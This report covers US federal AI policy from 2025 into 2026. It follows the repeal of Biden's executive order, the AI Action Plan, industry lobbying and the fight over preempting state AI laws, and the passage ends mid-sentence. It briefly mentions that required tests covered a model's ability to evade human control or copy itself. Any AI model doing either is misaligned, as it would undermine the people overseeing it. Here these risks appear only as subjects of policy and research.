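# US federal AI policy since 2025: deregulation, industry lobbying and the turn to voluntary oversight

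## How the US federal government can act on AI, and where policy stood in January 2025

The United States has no general law on artificial intelligence. Presidents and federal agencies have made most national AI policy through executive orders, export licenses, conditions on government purchases, and voluntary commitments from companies. After Donald Trump returned to the presidency on January 20, 2025, his administration removed his predecessor Joe Biden's AI rules and tried to stop states from enforcing their own. In 2026, after AI models with strong hacking abilities appeared, the administration set up a voluntary review of new models but still refused binding limits. AI companies influenced much of this policy, though people disagree about how much.

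The government's choice of legal instrument matters a lot because some carry penalties and others rely on companies' goodwill. The six most important for AI are listed here, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Instrument | Who creates it | Who can undo it | Can the government punish a company under it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or by a two-thirds vote of both houses over a veto | Congress, or a court that finds it unconstitutional | Yes, where the statute sets penalties |
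| Agency rule | A federal agency, using power that Congress gave it | The agency, Congress or a court | Yes, where the statute behind the rule sets penalties |
| Export control | The Commerce Department, for most goods with civilian uses | The Commerce Department, the president or Congress | Yes, with civil and criminal penalties |
| Procurement condition | The White House budget office or the agency that is buying, sometimes on Congress's instruction | The same bodies | It can lose the contract |
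| Executive order | The president | The same president, a later one, a court and often Congress | Only through a statute that the order invokes |
| Voluntary commitment | The company, usually at the government's request | The company | No |

### What each instrument can do

The ranking is rough because most of the lower rows get their force from the first. An agency can write a binding rule only where Congress has given it the power. It normally has to publish a draft and take public comments before the rule takes effect, and to follow the same steps to repeal it. Rules are therefore slow to make and repeal, and opponents can sue over either.

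Export controls can move much faster. Congress has given the executive branch part of its constitutional power over foreign commerce, according to *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), a report by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date, the Commerce Department licenses exports of "dual-use" goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military applications.

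The Commerce Department can impose export controls on a whole class of goods or on a single company. It does the latter through an is-informed letter, which tells the company that it needs a license to export a named item, even if the item did not require one before. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent such letters to chip companies in 2022, before issuing a broader rule on chip exports to China that October. A lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) described the letters as a way to get ahead of formal regulation. This power concerns exports, so it does not by itself let Commerce write general safety rules for products that Americans use at home.

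Procurement conditions apply only to companies that want to sell to the government. A 2022 law required the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, to ensure that federal AI contracts protected privacy, civil rights and government data. The office did so in a memorandum, which it replaced under Trump in April 2025. Such terms can change without a vote in Congress, even when Congress asked for them.

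An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. The Constitution doesn't mention executive orders, and no statute grants a general power to issue them, but lawyers widely accept that the president has this power. An order's legal effect can come from the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or from a power that Congress has delegated (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*). An order about how agencies themselves use AI can usually rest on the president's authority to manage the executive branch. An order that puts duties on private companies generally needs a statute behind it, and any penalty comes from that statute.

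When someone challenges an executive order, courts use a test that Justice Robert Jackson set out in a 1952 case about President Truman's seizure of steel mills. A president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the act, doubtful when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has decided otherwise. A president can sign an order in an afternoon, but a successor can revoke even a lawful one just as quickly.

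Voluntary commitments need no legal authority, let companies try different methods, and can apply across countries with different legal systems. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges these advantages but also lists risks. A company can decline to join, carry out only part of what it promised, or keep its promises in ways that no outsider can check. It may also receive public credit for a promise that did not change its conduct.

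### Preemption, and why an executive order cannot override state law

States can also regulate AI, unless federal law displaces, or "preempts", their laws. Preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds judges in every state to it.

*Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) divides the Supreme Court's cases into express and implied preemption. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation explicitly states that it displaces state law. Courts find implied preemption when federal regulation is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that it leaves states no room to regulate, as in nuclear safety. They also find it when state law conflicts with federal law, either because a company cannot obey both or because the state's rule obstructs Congress's purpose. For example, if Congress required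 AI developers to keep certain test results secret, a state law requiring them to publish the same results would be preempted, even if the federal statute did not mention state law.

In all these cases the courts look for Congress's purpose. They sometimes also presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare, though the Supreme Court has applied that presumption unevenly. Because there is no general federal AI statute and there are few federal rules on AI, state AI laws have little to conflict with.

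A president cannot fill that gap alone. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) explains that Congress can preempt state AI laws by legislating, but a president generally cannot do so by decree. An executive order is an instruction to the president's own officials, and no statute gives the president a general power to cancel state AI laws. The president can, however, tell the Justice Department to sue states, tell agencies to look for grants they can withhold, or ask a regulator to consider a rule that might preempt state laws. Trump took this route in December 2025. State laws stay in force meanwhile, unless a court blocks them or the state gives way.

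Whether preemption is wise is a separate debate that long predates AI. Supporters want federal specialists to write one set of rules for companies that sell nationally. Opponents say that states can test different policies, that state lawmakers are closer to voters, and that state courts compensate people whom federal rules overlook. AI adds a further difficulty, because a federal law could remove state rules without replacing them.

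### What existed in January 2025

Congress had passed very little legislation that bound AI companies. Its members had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning artificial intelligence since 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Nearly half of those enacted were provisions in spending or defense bills. The broadest, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, coordinated federal research and set up an advisory committee. None of the enacted measures created broad powers to regulate the development or use of AI.

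The disagreement over a broad federal AI law was partly about timing. Supporters argued that clear rules would help the industry as well as the public by reducing legal uncertainty and earning public trust. Opponents argued that existing laws already covered many of the risks, that companies were taking steps to regulate themselves, and that new duties would burden small firms most and slow the country in its competition with China. Meanwhile, Colorado passed a consumer protection law on AI in May 2024, and California passed several AI disclosure laws that September, although its governor vetoed a bill that would have required safety tests for the largest models.

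The main federal measure was Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023). It gave more than 50 federal agencies over 100 tasks, on subjects from civil rights to immigration. Most concerned the government's own conduct. Section 4.2, the part that applied to AI companies, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control.

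Such a company had to report its training plans and how it protected training against sophisticated attackers. It had to disclose who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine what a model does) and how it protected them. It also had to report the results of its red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what it had done in response. Until the government issued its own testing guidance, the company had to report any tests it had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

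Dangerous abilities are hard to measure before a model exists, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. Until Commerce wrote a better definition, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would reach the 10^26 threshold in about eleven and a half days, though real training runs take longer because they fall short of the theoretical maximum.

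These provisions imposed a duty to report but did not let Commerce refuse permission to train or release a model. Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. In Richards's terms this was delegated power, which gave the duty more force than a bare instruction to agencies. A court could still have questioned how far a statute about defense production extends to commercial software. Trump ended the duty on his first day back in office by revoking the order, which did not require settling that question.

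The government's testing body was the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had created within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute evaluated models that companies chose to share and worked on testing methods. It had no power to demand access to a model or to stop a release. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.

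That left the voluntary commitments. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to a list of eight with the Biden White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, which made 15, and Apple followed in July 2024. The September list is in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies promised to:

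- test their systems before release, partly with independent experts;
- share information about risks with one another, governments and researchers;
- protect unreleased model weights;
- make it easy for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated content;
- publish their systems' capabilities and limitations;
- research risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy;
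- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer.

The White House called these promises "an important bridge to government action", and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force. Their scope was a weak point from the start, because the July text applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released. A company could therefore match the best existing model without being covered. In September officials changed the text to cover models more powerful than the company's own best.

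Enforcement was weaker still. The companies accepted some outside oversight, but the announcement did not say who would audit them or hold them accountable, as PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) reported the same day. Wang and colleagues later split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked them against what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

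These figures measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private. A low score could mean that a company broke its promises or that it kept them without saying so, and the public had no way to tell which. Revoking Biden's order did not cancel the commitments, because they had never depended on it.

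### How an industry can influence policy

Companies have several legal ways to influence what the government does. They pay lobbyists, who register with Congress and file regular public reports on their clients and the subjects they raise. Federal law bars corporations from giving directly to candidates for federal office, but they can fund super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they give nothing to candidates. Companies and their executives also donate to projects that matter to a president, such as an inauguration. The limits on campaign gifts do not apply to these donations. People also move between company jobs and government posts, taking their knowledge, contacts and sympathies with them.

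Executives of the largest firms can also get meetings with the White House. In May 2023, Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris convened the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the White House held another meeting, on cybersecurity, at the companies' request. Officials also depend on companies for technical advice. Biden's order directed the Energy Department to consult private AI laboratories, as appropriate, while building tools to test their models.

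## January to July 2025: repeal of the Biden order and the AI Action Plan

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda that he canceled in a single document, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The opening paragraphs cite diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism" among the reasons for the cancellations, but do not mention AI.

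Three days later, he set out a new AI policy in a short order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Its stated goal was "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump gave his science, AI and national security advisers 180 days to write an action plan. They also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new goal, as far as the law allowed, and offer every available exemption until those changes were made. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two Biden-era memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. It replaced them in April.

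The repeal's main legal effect was to end developers' duty to report their training plans, security measures and test results. That duty lapsed at once because it rested on the order. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it, so no regulation kept the duty in force. Guidance that agencies had already issued remained in place until each agency withdrew its own. The Defense Production Act also stayed in force, so a later president could try to use it to require such reports again.

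### The administration's reasons

Vice President JD Vance gave the fullest early account of the administration's thinking at an AI summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. The first summit in the series, held in Britain in 2023, had been about AI safety, but Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity. He argued that success in AI would come from building power plants and chip factories, not from "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He made four promises, according to lmmx's online *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (2025): the administration would keep American AI the world standard, avoid excessive regulation, keep AI free of ideological bias, and ensure workers benefited.

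He argued against regulation partly because of its effect on small companies. He said Europe's privacy law had burdened smaller firms with endless compliance costs, and that some had blocked European users. He also suspected the motives of large companies that ask for safety rules, and said officials should ask whether those rules would benefit the public or the company.

This argument has some merit, because a fixed compliance cost is a greater burden for a small firm. However, it fits European privacy law better than the order Trump had just revoked. The computing threshold for Biden's reporting duty was far beyond the budgets of most startups. In its later action plan, the administration objected instead to the rules that might have followed, saying that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

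Vance's complaint about bias concerned what critics call "woke" AI. He recalled image generators that had depicted George Washington as Black, and said that the administration would never let American AI restrict free speech. Without naming China, he warned other governments against buying cheap, subsidized technology from authoritarian states. Bloomberg's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* quoted him as saying that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on US technology companies. Near the end of the speech, he added that he was not dismissing all concerns about safety. The Associated Press (2025) reported that more than 60 nations signed a joint statement at the summit, but the United States did not.

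Other supporters of deregulation talked about China more directly. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that anyone could download, on the day of Trump's inauguration. In Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025), Matt Perault, head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called the release a "Sputnik moment" and said the country could not respond well with different laws in every state. In a White House (2025) statement that July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said "Winning the AI Race is non-negotiable".

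### The officials who set policy

Three of the administration's main AI officials came from AI companies or the firms that invest in them. David Sacks, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, became Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto, often called the AI czar. Michael Kratsios, chief technology officer in Trump's first term and then an executive at the AI data company Scale AI, became director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Sriram Krishnan, the senior White House policy adviser on AI, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which POLITICO Tech's *How should states regulate AI?* described in early 2025 as having ties to the administration.

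Sacks served as a special government employee, a part-time status that let him keep his job at Craft. Federal law bars officials, including part-time ones, from working on matters that affect their own finances unless they receive a waiver. The White House granted Sacks two waivers in 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. It reasoned that he had sold or was selling most of the relevant holdings, and that the rest were too small to affect his judgment. In November 2025, The New York Times reported that he still had stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied having a conflict of interest. He stepped down as AI czar in March 2026 but stayed on as co-chair, with Kratsios, of the president's council of science advisers.

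A waiver makes an official's participation lawful, but it does not remove the financial interest. Venture capital firms tend to gain when startups face fewer rules, so Vance's argument about small companies also suited investors such as Craft and Andreessen Horowitz. Officials from venture capital bring technical knowledge that the government often lacks, and they may have believed in deregulation long before they had money at stake.

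### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. Under Biden, the institute's mission had covered public safety and individual rights as well as national security. Lutnick narrowed its testing to security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and told it to look for hidden vulnerabilities and foreign influence in rival countries' AI. He also asked it to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

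Much of the practical work continued. CAISI could still make voluntary agreements with developers to test their models, and it signed more of them in 2026, but it gained no new powers over companies.

### The AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025

In February, the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for ideas for the action plan. It had received 10,068 relevant responses by the March 15 deadline, according to the official archive, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*. The plan lists Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio, who was also acting national security adviser, as its authors. The plan contained more than 90 federal actions, and Dean Ball, an adviser in Kratsios's office, was the main staff drafter, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. The Hill and Valley Forum, a technology policy group, and the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, hosted the launch event.

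The authors divided the plan into three "pillars":

- "Accelerate AI Innovation" covered deregulation, open models, research, worker training and the government's own use of AI. Agencies were to find and repeal rules that hinder AI. Officials would also review Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden, in case their legal theories put undue burdens on AI.
- "Build American AI Infrastructure" covered data centers, electricity, chip factories and cybersecurity. Data centers would get easier environmental permits and access to federal land.
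- "Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security" covered exports to allies, tighter enforcement of chip controls, and tests of AI models for national security risks.

Under the AI Action Plan, agencies were to consider each state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding discretionary AI funds, and to limit funding where state rules might make it less effective. The plan also said that Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws, but did not define "prudent". It did not propose that Congress override state AI laws. The Senate had rejected a moratorium on such laws three weeks earlier. Trump was blunter at the launch, saying that the country needed "a single federal standard, not 50 different states regulating this industry", according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

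Trump signed three executive orders the same day to carry out parts of the plan. One sped up federal permits for large data centers and their power supplies. Another gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a program to export complete packages of American AI, including chips, models and applications.

The third order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, required agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The free-market Cato Institute had warned in an earlier comment that efforts to combat ideological bias could stifle experimentation, and urged officials to oppose government-imposed bias instead. Neutrality is also hard to define, and whoever judges it gains some influence over what models say.

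The plan was not law, but the president could largely direct the parts that concerned agencies' own spending, purchasing and permits. American Action Forum's *The AI Action Plan* argued that the plan's steps to protect AI innovation would be unenforceable without Congress, which is right about state laws but too strong for those parts. The plan's first recommendation, a request for public comments on federal rules that hinder AI, led to a Federal Register (2025) notice that September.

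#### The safety measures

Vance's speech might have suggested that the plan would ignore safety, but it contained several measures that safety researchers had wanted. In one passage the authors wrote that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", which makes the systems hard to use where lives are at stake. They recommended a research program, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on three problems:

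- interpretability, or explaining why a model produces a given output;
- control, or keeping a system within the limits its operators set;
- robustness, or making a model resist inputs designed to fool it.

The AI Action Plan also recommended that CAISI work with developers to test frontier models for their potential use in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. The plan argued that because American models were the most advanced, their risks would probably show what rival countries' models could do later. Its other recommendations included creating a center for sharing information about AI security threats and planning how to respond when AI systems fail.

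The plan's firmest safety measure concerned biology. It would require every institution with federal research funding to buy custom DNA from suppliers that check orders for dangerous sequences and verify who their customers are. The government would enforce this requirement rather than rely on the institutions' assurances, and an institution that refused would risk its funding.

None of these measures required an AI company to test a model, report a result or delay a release. The binding parts applied to agencies, contractors and federally funded researchers, while developers could choose whether to cooperate.

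### What the companies asked for, and what they got

The companies' written submissions from March 2025 make it possible to check how closely the plan followed their wishes.

OpenAI (2025) proposed that companies work with the Commerce Department on a "purely voluntary" basis and share information about their models' risks and capabilities. In return, they would get threat intelligence, protection from liability, and relief from state laws on the security of frontier models. The company counted 781 AI-related bills in the states that year, but acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could preempt them. It also wanted to train on copyrighted material under the "fair use" doctrine, which permits some uses without the owner's consent. OpenAI argued that without that access, American companies would lose to Chinese ones that ignored copyright, and the race would be "effectively over".

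Anthropic (2025) asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, improve security at AI laboratories, and build 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, but did not ask for preemption. It also asked for tighter chip controls, including on the H20, which Nvidia had designed for sale to China within existing limits. Anthropic said developers should have to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence of them, but that the government first had to be able to gather that evidence.

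Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) said that policymakers had "paid disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI. Google wanted preemption of state laws on frontier models, access to copyrighted data, faster permits for power lines, and easier recruitment of foreign experts. It complained that Biden's chip export rules overburdened American cloud companies. But it also asked the government to keep existing limits on AI use in national security.

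Meta focused mainly on open models, because it let outsiders download its Llama models. It urged officials not to restrict such models and to use them in government where possible, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. Meta also wanted Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted data is fair use, Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reported.

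Andreessen Horowitz presented itself as a voice for "Little Tech", its name for startups. *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) argued that startups were important to American competitiveness. The firm had already called for federal preemption of state rules on AI development. More broadly, it held that laws should target harmful uses of AI and leave model development alone, a position that *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* (Perault and McCune, 2025) later restated.

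The table sets the main requests beside the plan. "Already intended" means that the administration had announced the same aim before the companies filed.

| Request | Some of the companies asking | What the plan contained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preempt state laws on frontier AI | OpenAI, Google, Andreessen Horowitz | Possible limits on funds for states; no preemption bill | Partly granted |
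| Allow training on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Nothing | Not granted |
| Keep a federal body that tests models with developers | OpenAI, Anthropic | A central role for CAISI | Granted |
| Leave open models unrestricted | Meta | Release decisions left to developers, with federal support | Granted |
| Speed up permits and power for data centers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Easier permits and federal land; no 50-gigawatt target | Mostly granted; already intended |
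| Help agencies adopt AI faster | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | Simpler purchasing and wider staff access | Granted |
| Tighten chip controls | Anthropic | Stronger enforcement; nothing on the H20 | Partly granted |
| Share threat intelligence with AI companies | OpenAI, Anthropic | Joint security work and an information-sharing center | Granted |
| Track AI's effects on jobs | Anthropic | More federal data analysis and a research hub | Granted |
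| Make it easier to hire foreign experts | Google | Nothing | Not granted |

The plan's most striking omission was copyright, an issue on which three of the largest companies had asked for help. An analysis from Georgetown Law called the omission a "surprising snub" to the industry. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The White House's AI Action Plan* suggested that the plan left copyright out because the president may lack the authority to address it. Courts decide what counts as fair use, and an executive order could not have settled the lawsuits already before them. Trump did side with the companies in his speech at the launch, saying they could not be expected to pay for every article a model learned from.

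Immigration was also a political problem. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a review by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), noted that skilled immigration divides Trump's own supporters. The administration had blocked sales of the H20 chip to China in April, then reversed itself in July, shortly before the plan came out.

### What the comparison can prove

Critics soon called the plan a favor to large technology companies (Edwards, 2025, *White House unveils sweeping plan to “win” global AI race through deregulation*). Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the recommendations reflected its own submission, though it still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards for developers. CSET also found that the plan included many ideas from prominent respondents.

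The similarity between the companies' requests and the policy does not show that the requests caused it, because the companies may have been following officials. Trump had made energy a priority on his first day, and Anthropic praised him for it in its submission. Vance had promised light regulation a month before the companies wrote. They also wrote to please their audience. OpenAI opened with a quotation from Trump's January order, and Google borrowed Vance's phrase about catching "lightning in a bottle".

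It is also hard to credit any one company with a request that many groups made. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) found preemption, permissive copyright rules and infrastructure among the common themes of technology companies' submissions. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had asked for DNA screening, interpretability research or a ban on "woke" models in government, so those parts of the plan must have come from elsewhere.

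Better evidence of influence would be a case where officials adopted an unusual request they had shown no earlier sign of supporting. The closest case is the AI Safety Institute. In March OpenAI suggested "reimagining" it as a single "front door" through which companies could deal with the government. In June Lutnick kept the institute, renamed it CAISI, and made it the industry's main contact in government for testing. The similarity makes it plausible that OpenAI influenced the decision, although Commerce officials could have had the same idea independently.

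The refusals show that companies did not simply dictate the plan, but they are weak evidence that the administration was independent of the industry. Companies disagreed with one another, most clearly over chip exports, so no plan could have satisfied them all. Written submissions also leave out private meetings and the views that officials brought from earlier jobs. Krishnan, for example, already knew Andreessen Horowitz's views on AI regulation from working there.

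## May 2025 to December 2026: the attempt to override state AI laws

OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had all asked for federal preemption of state laws on AI development, which only Congress could provide outright. Republican leaders tried to pass it in a budget bill in mid-2025 and again in a defense bill that November. After both attempts failed, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to pressure the states. In 2026 a House Republican and a House Democrat proposed a bill that would trade preemption for federal safety duties. By late November 2026 Congress had passed none of these proposals, and the administration had not won a court ruling against a state AI law.

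### The state laws at stake

State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025), and states had enacted hundreds of AI laws in the several years before. Many of those laws deal with narrow problems such as deepfake scams. The fight over preemption has centered on Colorado's law against discrimination by AI and on newer laws about the safety of frontier models.

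Colorado's 2024 act covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or whether to approve a loan. It would have required companies that built or used these systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats people because of race, sex, disability and similar traits. The act never took effect because legislators postponed it from February to June 2026 and then replaced it.

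California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. The law applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold Biden's order used. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of dangers.

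New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, after the governor negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. An industry-funded super PAC later targeted Alex Bores, who helped write the act. Illinois legislators passed a similar bill, SB 315, in 2026. Unlike the California and New York laws, it requires outside audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

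### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a moratorium on state AI laws to Trump's main budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The last term was broad enough to cover ordinary software that scores or ranks people. The moratorium exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. It created no federal rules to replace those it would have suspended.

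The House passed the bill by a single vote on May 22. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said afterward that she had not known about the AI clause and would have voted no if she had.

In the Senate, the moratorium also had to meet the rules for budget bills, which need only a simple majority but cannot include provisions that have no real effect on federal spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the effort, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband funding, which states would give up if they kept enforcing their AI laws. His first version put states' shares of a $42 billion program at risk. He later said that the condition applied only to a new $500 million fund, but opponents argued that the wording still put the rest of the $42 billion at risk.

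The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to pass the moratorium. Others in the industry opposed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called it too blunt in The New York Times and asked for a federal transparency standard instead.

Much of the opposition came from Trump's own party. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to remove the clause. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and more than 260 state legislators also objected. Republican critics in the Senate included Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to keep her state's law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices.

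Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a compromise in the last days of June. It shortened the ban to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses, as long as those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Child safety groups and others objected that this condition could cancel the exemptions. Blackburn withdrew her support within about a day and proposed removing the whole clause. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

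The idea had more support among senators than the margin suggests. After the compromise collapsed, every Republican except Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to remove the clause, including Cruz. But Democrats and their allies held only 47 of the 100 seats, so they needed Republican votes to remove it.

### The defense bill

In November 2025 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, tried again to override state AI laws, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defense bill every year, so lawmakers often attach unrelated measures to it. Trump supported the plan on social media, repeating his call for a single federal standard and warning that China would otherwise catch up easily.

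Opponents criticized the proposal before Scalise had published any text. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, called it "a poison pill". Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology told Quinlan that the proposal had nothing to do with defense and showed how much the technology industry wanted preemption. Republican governors objected again, including Sanders and Florida's Ron DeSantis, who called it a subsidy to big technology companies. In early December, Scalise conceded that the defense bill was the wrong place for the measure, and Congress passed the bill without it.

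The White House had already drafted an executive order as another way to override state AI laws. The draft, which reporters saw in November, would set up a team of lawyers to challenge these laws and restrict funding to states with "onerous" ones.

### What the December 2025 order did

Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025. Its full text is in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Each clause directs federal officials to use a power they already have, or might have:

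- Section 3 gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. It suggested arguing that these laws regulate interstate commerce unconstitutionally or conflict with existing federal regulations.
- Section 4 gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. At a minimum, the list had to identify laws that require models to alter truthful outputs, and laws that might force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
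- Section 5 told Commerce to deny states on the list some of their remaining broadband money, as far as federal law allowed. It covered "non-deployment" funds, which are left over after a state has paid for building networks. Other agencies had to consider whether they could withhold grants from states with conflicting AI laws unless those states agreed not to enforce them.
- Section 6 told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, to begin considering a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
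- Section 7 told the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.
- Section 8 told David Sacks and Michael Kratsios to write a recommendation for a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws.

Other clauses of the order depended on the Commerce list. The broadband penalty applied only to states on the list, and the FCC chairman's 90-day deadline would start only when Commerce published it. The order also required officials to consult Sacks at almost every step. This gave an adviser who still worked at a venture capital firm a say in which state laws the government would target.

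Section 8 of the order exempted state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI, but only from the recommended legislation. The clauses on lawsuits and funding had no such exemptions, so the task force could still challenge a child safety law.

The broadband clause was easier to challenge in court than a condition set by Congress, because the Constitution gives Congress control of federal spending and agencies can add conditions to a grant only where a statute allows it. Senators had refused a similar condition in July. The order's drafters seem to have expected the legal objection, since they limited the penalty to what federal law permits.

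### What the order achieved

The task force's main target was Colorado, the only state the order criticized by name. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department challenged the state's AI act in court. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relied mainly on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

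The administration got much of what it wanted in Colorado without winning a case, though the lawsuits were probably not the only reason. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original act in 2024, and legislators had postponed it in August 2025, months before Trump's order. Because legislators rewrote the act, no judge decided whether the task force's arguments were sound.

In July the FTC also criticized the Colorado act, although *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) notes that the state had already repealed it. On July 1, almost four months after the order's deadline, the agency's two commissioners voted to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. In the draft, the FTC warned that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI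 Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*.

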